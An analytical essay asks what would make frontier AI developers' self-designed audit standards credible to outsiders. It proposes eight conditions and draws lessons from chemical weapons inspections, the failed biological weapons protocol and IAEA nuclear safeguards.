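# Audit standards that AI developers design for themselves, and what would make them credible

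## What outsiders need before they can believe an audit

An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Accountants audit the books of public companies, and inspectors audit farms that sell organic food. Auditing is still new in artificial intelligence (AI). The leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. These standards are self-designed because each company writes the framework that applies to it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether the companies follow their frameworks.

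Outsiders such as customers, insurers, legislators and the public cannot easily check whether an AI company meets its own standards. The company holds the training records, the logs of its internal AI systems, the incident reports and the minutes of decisions to release a model. Publishing more of this would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The company also gains from a clean report, which can win it contracts, investment and cheaper insurance. Its own assurance is therefore weak evidence, because a company that violated its standards would have strong reason to give the same assurance. An auditor can examine the unpublished evidence on outsiders' behalf, but they then need a reason to believe the auditor.

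### Evaluations, audits and third parties

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might set a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The count is a measurement, and nobody passes or fails until somebody states a requirement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, draws the line in the same place: testing determines a characteristic of a thing, while an audit determines how far the thing meets requirements fixed beforehand. *AI auditing* (2024) adds a purpose to the definition. An audit should feed into some consequential judgement about the technology, or it is only an assessment. (Usage is not uniform. Brundage and colleagues also call it evaluation when someone studies a company's practices.)

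Evaluations can supply evidence for an audit, but they can't replace it. For example, a framework might forbid the release of a model above some danger level until the company has strengthened its safeguards. A test shows the model's danger level, but an auditor needs records and interviews to establish when managers learned of the result and what they did next. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes a similar rule from aviation, where evidence has to come from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on a whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

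Auditors also sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the organisation examines itself. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the check is still first-party if an outside consultant does it for the organisation and under its control. A customer or other user carries out a second-party check. A third-party check is done by someone who is neither the audited organisation nor its customer.

Sources define "third party" differently. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry in which the European Union's railway agency reproduces another ISO definition, lists government agencies among third-party auditors, whereas ISO/IEC's vocabulary counts regulators who act for consumers as second parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, which would exclude most accounting firms. In the plainer sense used here,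 a third party may still take the audited company's money, so the label is little help in deciding whether to believe the auditor's report.

An audit scheme's credibility depends on who writes the standard, who checks, who pays, who sees the result and who acts on it. These arrangements vary independently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares schemes across American industries. Makers of children's products choose and pay a private laboratory, and the findings need not be made public. Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions in California also choose and pay their checkers, but the findings must be made public. Public inspectors examine nursing homes at the regulator's expense and must disclose what they find. Public inspectors also audit clinical trials, but they don't have to disclose their findings.

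Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many early "external" assessments were hybrids, in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto unfavorable findings. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit with these features and little follow-up may work no differently from a first-party audit.

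### What a clean report is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the auditor reports what it finds. Suppose 20 of 100 firms violate a standard. Compliant firms always get a clean report, and a skilled auditor catches 16 of the 20 violators, or 80%.

Suppose 20 of 100 firms are in violation and an auditor detects 16 of them. If it reports everything it finds, the 80 compliant firms and the four violators it missed receive clean reports. An outsider who reads a clean report can then put the chance of a violation at 4 in 84, or about 4.8%, down from 20% before the audit. If the same auditor reports only a quarter of the violators it finds, it exposes four firms and gives the other 12 clean reports. Now 16 of the 96 firms with clean reports are in violation, so the chance falls only from 20% to about 16.7%, and the outsider learns little from a clean report.

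In general, if *p* is the share of firms in violation, *d* the chance that the auditor discovers a violation and *r* the chance that it reports what it has discovered, then

P(violation | clean report) = *p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *p* *dr*).

An auditor's effect on an outsider's confidence depends only on the probability of finding a violation multiplied by the probability of reporting it once found. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes a matching definition of audit quality from the accounting scholar DeAngelo (1981): the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. An honest but weak auditor who finds a fifth of violations leaves the outsider with the same 16.7% chance of a violation after a clean report as the skilled one who hides three quarters of the violations found. Better access helps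 little if the auditor still hides that many. Even if the skilled auditor found every violation, reporting only a quarter of them would lower the figure from 16.7% to just 15.8%.

The outsider also has to guess *r*. In Simunic and Stein's account, readers cannot watch the audit itself, so they use the auditor's name to revise their estimate of error. If a reader thinks the auditor is equally likely to be the candid one or the quiet one, a clean report still leaves the reader with an 11% estimate of the chance of violation, even if the auditor was candid. This hurts honest firms, which gives them their own reason to want an auditor whom strangers trust. Quiet auditors do exist in practice. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that where Indian plants chose and paid their auditors, 29% of audits falsely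 reported pollution readings as within the limit.

The example favors auditing by assuming that everybody knows what a violation is and that no compliant firm ever gets a bad report. But it also omits a possible benefit of auditing, because it holds the number of violators fixed when firms that expect exposure may start to comply.

### Eight conditions and a test for each

The following conditions bear on whether an outsider has good reason to believe an audit.

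1. A standard precise enough to fail. *Can someone describe, before the audit begins, conduct that would fail it?*
2. Outsiders' say in writing and amending the standard. *Can people outside the industry get a clause changed when the industry would rather keep it?*
3. Access the company cannot withdraw. *When the auditor asks for an awkward record, must the company produce it?*
4. An auditor independent in selection, pay and career. *Could the auditor report a violation without losing income or a future job?*
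5. A means of finding undeclared activity. *Could the auditor discover something the company never mentioned?*
6. Publication without the company's approval. *Can a damaging finding reach the public over the company's objection?*
7. A consequence for failure. *Does a company that fails lose something it wants to keep?*
8. Someone who checks the auditors. *Does anybody inspect or repeat the auditors' work, with the power to punish bad work?*

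An auditor finds a larger share of violations if it has guaranteed access and a way to detect undeclared activity. It reports a larger share of what it finds if it is independent and free to publish. Oversight of auditors gives outsiders some basis for estimating both shares. The quality of the standard determines what counts as a violation, and the consequences for violations affect how many firms commit them.

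An audit standard needs precise wording, because a vague one can do harm by lending credibility to inadequate work. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines an American standard for testing the software that forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA samples. All five published audit reports it reviews could pass as compliant, but all fell short of the standard's purpose. The standard's drafters had wanted laboratories to restrict use of the software wherever tests showed it failing, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to undefined terms and to requirements built on verbs such as "address" and "consider", which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing. At least one court had nevertheless counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results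 as evidence.

A fair drafting procedure was not enough to make that standard precise. The body that produced it was bound by the American National Standards Institute's rules on openness, balance and lack of dominance by any one interest. Jin and colleagues still want a wider range of people to help draft standards, because the organisations that must apply a standard tend to prefer flexibility. Outsiders also need a say in amendments. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program that in early 2023 used language models to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier audits of the models had not tested for this use. The paper proposes a standing board that keeps rewriting the standards and gives a say to people whom AI systems harm.

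Auditors can miss serious problems when the company being audited controls what they see. Raji and colleagues cite a study of factory monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose auditors missed major violations partly because managers had first screened the documents and interviewees. The remedy is an inspection right, which is a power to enter, see records and question staff that the inspected party cannot withdraw at will. For voluntary audits, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the two sides agree on access rights before the work starts and that the developer give a specific reason for any refusal. These terms are much better than nothing, but the developer can still choose not to invite the auditor back.

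An auditor with complete access to everything a company declares can still miss what it leaves out. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor might correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled without knowing that the company is running a riskier model internally. Surprise visits are one answer. In a study of 205 English hospitals that Raji and colleagues cite, patients rated the wards cleaner during periods of inspection, which suggests that staff were cleaning for the inspectors. Announced visits, however, may be better at revealing organisational problems.

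Much of the evidence on independence concerns money. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes companies "opinion-shopping" for the laxer auditor, and Raji and colleagues report that motorists similarly tend to move to garages that pass their cars. Familiarity also affects independence. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors regularly to prevent this has had mixed results, because a new auditor must learn the firm from scratch. Appointment by a public body reduces conflicts of interest, but *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that it may cause delays, and that private auditors may get less access than a public authority would.

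Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, a seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled the scope, handled the publicity and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results. Some secrecy is reasonable, and Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive material from the public report, while the auditor keeps editorial control and states whether the missing passages matter to the conclusions. They would also send serious findings to the company's board and, if the board does nothing, to a government body, since the company could otherwise ignore a bad report.

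Raji and colleagues cite a study of accounting firms that found better audits where the American oversight body had the power to inspect the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

The eight conditions are a working list to be tested on the older cases, not an agreed standard. Raji and colleagues sort audit design under five headings. Davis and colleagues name three conditions from aerospace. Brundage and colleagues have eight principles of their own, including continuous monitoring and a scale of AI Assurance Levels for stating how much confidence an audit supports, but none on penalties. A scheme might earn trust without meeting one of the conditions listed here, or meet them all on paper and still fail.

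### Why industries still help to write the standards

Few fields manage to keep industry out of drafting standards, though that would be a simple response to distrust of self-designed ones. The main reason is that the people who know how a plant or a model can go wrong mostly work for the companies that run them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to audit frontier AI by themselves, given how fast the systems change. A standard drafted without such people may require measurements that nobody can take, or omit the failure that an engineer would have thought of first.

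Industry also knows which secrets need protecting. Assessors who work on a company's premises will come across valuable information, some of it by accident. The usual compromise is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let assessors answer their question. Charnock and colleagues list several such limits: supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated operations, restricting what they may take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. The company is best placed to decide which operations are unrelated, and also to abuse that power.

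Companies may want strict rules. Leaders of the American aviation industry championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some mandatory certification, because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential until the federal government made flying safer. One firm's failure can also hurt its competitors, as the 2008 contaminated milk scandal hurt Chinese dairies, so careful firms have reason to want careless ones held to account. But Brundage and colleagues take the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning against too much self-certification. Regulators still needed the manufacturer's knowledge in 2018, as they had in 1926, and had come to defer to it.

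## Chemical weapons inspections shaped by the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Governments began signing the treaty in January 1993, after two decades of negotiation, and it came into force in April 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit commercial chemical plants to confirm that nobody is using them to make weapons. The companies that own the plants helped write the rules for these visits, but they do not choose or pay the inspectors, who enter under international and national law.

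A chemical weapons ban would have meant little without inspections of civilian industry. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, explains that nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. One chemical step converts thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, into mustard agent. Ordinary commercial equipment can do this, and satellites are unlikely to detect it. Nuclear safeguards, by comparison, cover a fairly small number of specialised facilities.

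### Why chemical companies joined the negotiations

Part of the American chemical industry produced poison gas during the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War later persuaded companies that military work could badly damage their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American trade body, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the association also preferred helping to shape the treaty to having a bad one imposed on it, and knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

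Negotiators and plant managers had started meeting informally at about the same time. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes visits that Pugwash, an international scientists' movement, organised to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s. Formal cooperation followed in 1989, when some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra. The companies present accounted for about 95% of the world's chemical production, and trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work for a ban. Afterwards, an industry forum that included the European chemical federations met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

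The associations wanted limits on how far inspectors could intrude and protection for trade secrets, but they also asked for more inspection. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections at any plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients, whether or not it handled the chemicals that most worried the negotiators. Production of those chemicals was concentrated in Western countries, so wider inspections would share the burden with competitors elsewhere. They would also make hiding weapons work in an ordinary plant riskier for a government.

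The negotiators widened the system, but by less than the industry had proposed. The US government at first favored the proposal, then backed away when it realized that routine inspections would reach sensitive military sites. On this point, the industry was more willing to be inspected than the government negotiating for it. Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage, to spare their young chemical industries.

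The industry's help doesn't explain why the talks succeeded when they did. *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (Moss, 2001) gives more weight to political change in the Soviet Union, which eased the mistrust that had held up negotiators for years.

### What the trial inspections tested

From the late 1980s, governments tested the draft rules in national trial inspections. Their own officials acted as international inspectors at working plants and reported to the negotiators in Geneva. The trials tested whether inspectors could confirm what a plant was making without learning how it made it. British practice inspections at military sites helped to develop managed access for the harder case, in which a state suspects a violation at a secret site. The CMA's president, Frederick Webber, told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (*Chemical Weapons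 Convention*, 1997) that companies had helped to write the inspection and record-keeping procedures, had repeatedly put them through "live fire tests", and had tried out the reporting forms.

Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the same hearing that sampling had exposed secrets in one of the US government's mock inspections. Chemists analysed soil and water from just outside the buildings of a rocket-propellant factory. From these samples, they could usually tell what type of propellant the factory made, and they identified key ingredients of some secret formulas.

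Two of the exercises took place at commercial chemical plants and relied on a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the compounds in it. At one plant, the analysts could still detect a batch at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, they worked out the product and some of the intermediate chemicals and reducing agents, and so learned part of the recipe.

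The negotiators knew of this danger, so they limited the "library" of compounds that inspectors could look for and kept samples on site unless analysis there left a question open. Bailey thought these precautions too weak. Her laboratory had found that residue stays in the instrument even after thorough cleaning, and a company that wanted to keep the contaminated parts would have to buy them for about $15,000 per inspection. A dishonest inspector could also collect air in a device disguised as a pen. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would manage inspections of American companies, replied that the Defense Department had worked out procedures for escorts to follow when inspectors used the instrument, which addresses the residue problem better than the risk of secret air sampling.

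### From declaration to inspection

The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, notes that this definition also covers poisons that nobody has discovered yet. Purposes are hard to inspect, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and set amounts above which a plant must report. A fourth category covers large producers of other organic chemicals.

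The table shows the rules that the Office of Technology Assessment sets out and the inspection counts that the director-general of the OPCW (2026) gave to member states.

| Category | Typical contents | Yearly amount that triggers a report | Notice of inspection | Longest routine visit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and their last-stage ingredients, with little or no commercial use | 100 g | 24 hours | Set for each site | 11 |
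| Schedule 2 | Possible agents and key ingredients, with some commercial use | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Old agents and other ingredients, with wide commercial use | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Most of the rest of the industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

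A company first reports to its own government. Each member state has a national authority that collects companies' figures and sends declarations to The Hague. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and forecasts for scheduled chemicals are due 60 or 90 days before the next year begins. Most companies have to provide little information. On the 1997 draft of the American form for unscheduled chemicals, which was three pages long, companies had to state where the plant was and roughly how much it produced, but not which chemicals.

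The OPCW then selects plants and notifies their governments. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance, and its officials escort the team on site. Many visits take place under a facility agreement, which sets the ground rules for that plant. The agreement is compulsory for Schedule 1 sites, normal for Schedule 2 sites unless the state and the OPCW waive it, and optional for the rest. The state and the OPCW conclude the agreement, but Reinsch said that under the American plans a company would help prepare for the negotiations and could attend them.

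Once inside, the inspectors check the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. At a Schedule 2 plant they have automatic access to areas specified beforehand, but they must negotiate to see anything else. Companies may cover sensitive equipment. At the Senate hearing Joseph Biden, then a senator, asked whether a company could shut down a process during a visit so that nobody could read its operating temperature. Reinsch said officials would ask the company what it wanted to hide and draw up an agreement to keep inspectors away from it. His answer was meant to reassure business, but it also shows how a government could be too generous to its own companies. Even with such an agreement, the inspectors must be able to establish that the plant is not making a banned chemical.

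Inspectors can ask for samples, although the OPCW prefers the plant's own staff to take and analyse them. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex forbids inspectors to reveal what they learn unless it bears on a violation. The International Council of Chemical Associations complained in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for a 2008 review of the treaty, that the criteria for passing or failing a sample were still poorly defined. It also said that no major problem had arisen with the OPCW's handling of confidential business information. This is fairly strong evidence that the OPCW kept the information safe, since the council's members would have had good reason to complain about a leak, although they might not have noticed a well-executed theft.

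### Inspectors who answer to governments

Companies influence the rules and how their own plants are inspected, but not whether an inspection takes place. The treaty obliges each state to admit inspectors and to pass laws that bind private firms. Member states fund the OPCW through annual contributions, so an inspector who reports a violation does not lose a client. This differs greatly from schemes in which a company picks and pays its own checker.

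Inspectors serve for no more than seven years, which leaves them little time to form close ties with the plants they visit. The organisation also loses expertise when they leave. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports continuing trouble in keeping the right mix of skills, and in 2024 member states agreed to let former inspectors return. The outside laboratories that analyse samples must pass regular proficiency tests to stay on the approved list.

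Perry Robinson describes a system in which national authorities monitor companies directly and the OPCW checks the declarations those authorities submit. This benefited companies because they could deal mainly with their own governments, which already held much of their confidential data. But the system works less well where a government is careless. In 2008 ICCA said that more than half of member states had yet to adopt the necessary laws. The concentration of a listed chemical at which companies had to report a mixture ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the country.

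Governments can also underfund the inspectorate, and a large member state can come close to cutting off inspectors' pay, a power no chemical company has. The OPCW completed 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported "restoring" the figure of 241, which suggests the programme had shrunk from that level. In March 2026 the director-general warned that rising costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the organisation from completing that year's plan. Later in the year, The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The organisation intended to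 pause operational activities in December.

The OPCW publishes how many plants it inspected and of what kind, but keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. If a state breaks the treaty, the other members can suspend its rights, recommend sanctions or take the matter to the United Nations. These measures apply to governments, which are responsible for punishing companies under their own laws.

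### Challenge inspections and undeclared sites

A routine inspection begins with a declared site. ICCA regards these visits as a way to build confidence and says they were never meant to detect violations. It wants governments to pursue suspected violations through challenge inspections instead.

Only a member state can request a challenge inspection, which can go to any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can cancel a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1996). The inspected state must make every reasonable effort to let the inspectors do their work, but it can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

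According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty came into force. Governments had instead asked for other missions, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. They have also taken milder steps. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that in March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain formally asked Russia for clarification under the treaty article that also provides for challenge inspections. A month earlier, the same five governments had announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs.

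The most likely reason for this restraint is political. A government that requests a challenge inspection publicly accuses another state, and gives that state a victory if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW's staff cannot make up for the lack of requests, because the secretariat has no power to start an investigation, as its head told member states in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The industry's preferred remedy for suspected cheating has therefore never been used, and the threat of it may deter less each year.

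Inspections can fail to uncover chemical weapons for years, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. The inspectors reported obstruction and deception for years, but they could not establish the full extent of the programme until the government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let them in. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The weapons belonged to a state, not a chemical company, but the inspectors had much stronger legal powers than a private auditor and still did not find them earlier.

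### The fight over American ratification

Even with the CMA's support, the treaty needed approval from two thirds of the US Senate. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out in April 1997 that the association had only 191 member companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He also argued that foreign inspectors would have wider search powers than American police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution gives companies some protection against unreasonable searches.

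Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, argued that inspections could expose trade secrets. Dixie produced no listed chemicals, but it would have to declare its site, and inspectors might then visit. Large producers of common plastics can buy their manufacturing methods from engineering firms, so an inspector would learn little of value from them. Dixie, however, made small batches of specialised chemicals by methods it had developed itself. Anybody who watched a reactor could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and Dixie would lose its advantage over competitors.

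Supporters answered mainly with estimates of how many sites would be affected. Reinsch expected about 2,000 American sites to file declarations, more than 90% of them on the short form, and about 40 to receive a routine inspection in a given year. That implied roughly a 2% chance per declared site each year, though the chance would be higher for sites with scheduled chemicals. Supporters also said that the government would get a search warrant if a company refused entry, and that managed access would protect the company's secrets. Bailey objected that managed access would not have helped at the propellant factory, because the analysts there had never needed to go indoors.

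Business was more divided than either side admitted. Bailey read out a letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals, who called it unacceptable to have a foreign inspection team inside the plant with almost unlimited access to its data. Webber then produced a letter of support from the CMA's board, which another senior Sterling executive had signed.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with many conditions. The conditions and the 1998 implementing law dealt with the constitutional objection by requiring a warrant whenever a company withheld consent. Without consent, a routine inspection required only an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection required a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

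Two other limits went further. No sample taken in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad, and the president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security interests. The treaty gives no state this right. American companies cannot turn inspectors away permanently, but their government has claimed the power to do so, and other governments could cite its example.

### The biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001

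The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In the 1990s its members tried to add one through a protocol that borrowed from the chemical treaty. In the 1998 draft, as Perry Robinson describes it, vaccine plants and certain other facilities would declare their activities, inspectors would occasionally visit declared sites, and a suspected violation could lead to an investigation. Civilian plants belonged in the system because the Soviet Union had built capacity for biological weapons inside its own pharmaceutical industry.

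The main American drug-industry association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits but was willing to accept investigations of specific allegations, with safeguards. Its members had a stronger reason for secrecy than most chemical firms, because a competitor might be able to grow the production strain from a tiny stolen sample. Perry Robinson was less convinced by the complaint that the protocol would impose a new type of burden, because drug companies in member states already came under the chemical treaty, and any of their sites could face a challenge inspection.

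The talks collapsed after the US government rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said that amendments could not fix it. Officials argued that the system would fail to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Trade secrets were thus among the government's stated reasons, but it had others that did not depend on the drug companies. A small culture can grow quickly into a large one, and a plant can clean its equipment between visits, so an inspection that finds nothing proves less in biology than in chemistry. The government also had its own secrets. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed classified American biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting national security information had also been a problem in the chemical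 talks, and a much greater one than protecting trade secrets, even though American negotiators often stressed trade secrets.

The history of the chemical treaty also suggests that business objections alone would not have been enough to make the administration reject the protocol. Presidents of both parties had backed that treaty, and the Senate approved it over the protests of Dixie Chemical and similar companies. The drug industry's opposition mattered because it left the protocol without a powerful business ally like the CMA in 1997, so a president who wanted to reject the draft had little to fear from industry. But the administration's doubts about verification and its wish to protect secret defence work would probably have led it to reject the draft even if the drug companies had stayed neutral.

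## Nuclear safeguards limited to declared sites

Operators of civilian nuclear plants accepted international inspectors decades before the chemical industry did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Those other members must also accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, carries out the checks with full-time inspectors funded by member governments.

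The treaty left the inspection rules to later negotiation, and a committee of governments drafted them in Vienna from June 1970 to March 1971. Under the committee's model agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, a state must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. On routine visits, however, inspectors could go only to declared locations, and within a plant only to agreed "strategic points". In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme outside these limits, partly at a research centre that the inspectors visited regularly.

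### How the committee settled on strategic points

The IAEA's safeguards system of the 1960s covered individual plants and shipments rather than whole countries, but it applied to equipment as well as nuclear material and gave inspectors a general right of access. The agency's staff based their first draft of safeguards for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on this system. According to *History of the IAEA*, by David Fischer, who ran the agency's external relations from 1957 to 1982, the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe pressed for extensive access. The members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, wanted less, and they succeeded in limiting safeguards to nuclear material and inspectors' routine access to strategic points.

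Under East Germany's agreement, printed in full in the country's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), routine inspectors may go "only to the strategic points" listed in a separate technical document, and may read the plant's records. The IAEA and the state pick these points, where inspectors can take key measurements or watch for tampering, when the agency examines the plant's design. Together, the points must provide all the information that safeguards require. An inspector who can reach every point should therefore be able to follow declared material through the plant, but this access doesn't help inspectors check a building next door where the state has declared nothing.

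According to Mueller (2003), the IAEA had wanted unlimited access to plants, access well before nuclear material arrived, and unlimited inspections on suspicion. It was refused the first two and got only a limited form of the third, because West Germany, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland worried about the effect on their nuclear industries. The agreement allowed "special inspections" anywhere in a country if the state's information was inadequate, but either the state had to consent or the IAEA's Board of Governors had to call the matter urgent and essential.

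### What West German and Japanese industry feared

West Germany and Japan had large civilian programmes and no nuclear weapons, so they would have to admit inspectors, while their competitors in the United States, Britain and France had no such duty under the treaty. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, writes that negotiators minimised human inspection to reduce the opportunities for industrial espionage. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, writes in *Safeguards* that industrialised states had feared safeguards would hold back their economic and technological development. In his view, the main guarantees against undue interference included the strategic points, the state's right to object to individual inspectors and a rule that the IAEA could demand only the minimum information it needed.

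The clearest evidence of a company's involvement comes from Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who attended many of the committee's meetings and published his own account alongside Ungerer's. He wanted inspectors to treat a plant as a set of closed blocks and measure what passed between them, to protect the proprietary information inside each block. He thought safeguards should deter diversion but did not need to catch anyone in the act. He considered inspectors' visits one method among several, and perhaps not the most reliable.

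West Germany's main contribution was technical. At the Nuclear Research Centre in Karlsruhe, Wolf Häfele, Karl Wirtz and their colleagues analysed the fuel cycle as a flow of material that instruments could measure at a few chosen places. Fischer reports that many people credited the two men with concepts in both the NPT's preamble, which already mentioned strategic points, and the 1971 agreement. *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant Similar to the WAK* (Hagen, Nentwich et al., 1970), which Häfele co-wrote, was produced under contract to the IAEA. The agency was taking advice on how to inspect reprocessing plants from a laboratory in a country whose plants it expected to inspect, though it had good reason to, since few others had studied the problem in such detail.

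Industry's influence on the limit was therefore strong but mostly indirect. Governments argued for the limit and could threaten to stay out of the treaty, and the Karlsruhe research gave it a technical justification. These governments did not get everything they wanted. Japan proposed that the IAEA check only whether each state was operating its own control system, but the committee gave the IAEA the right to make independent measurements. Euratom's ministers later tried to reduce the agency's role to spot checks on Euratom's inspectors, but the IAEA refused.

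### How inspectors account for plutonium

IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the published text of INFCIRC/153, makes material accountancy the main safeguard. The operator divides a plant into "material balance areas", measures what enters and leaves each one, and takes stock at intervals. The national authority keeps the accounts and reports them to Vienna. Inspectors then examine the records and make measurements of their own, and they use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. For each area and period, they calculate

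material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurements, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for would be zero unless material had gone missing. Real measurements have errors, so the IAEA must state the limits of accuracy along with the amount.

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in time to act. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. These figures make the standard more precise than many audit standards, but they may be too high. Fischer traces them to a United Nations study from the mid-1960s and notes a widespread belief that the nuclear powers use only about 4 kg of plutonium in a warhead. Lower figures would require more inspections and a larger budget.

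Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a reactor. But a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, handles liquids and powders that must be measured. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the uncertainty in its annual balance is 1% of that amount. The uncertainty is then about 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. If somebody removed one significant quantity, the balance would shift by only a tenth of the uncertainty, and inspectors would have little reason to suspect anything.

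If the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, inspectors would have to tolerate an apparent loss of up to about 132 kg to limit false alarms to 5% of years. Someone would then have to take about 263 kg before the inspectors had a 95% chance of raising the alarm.

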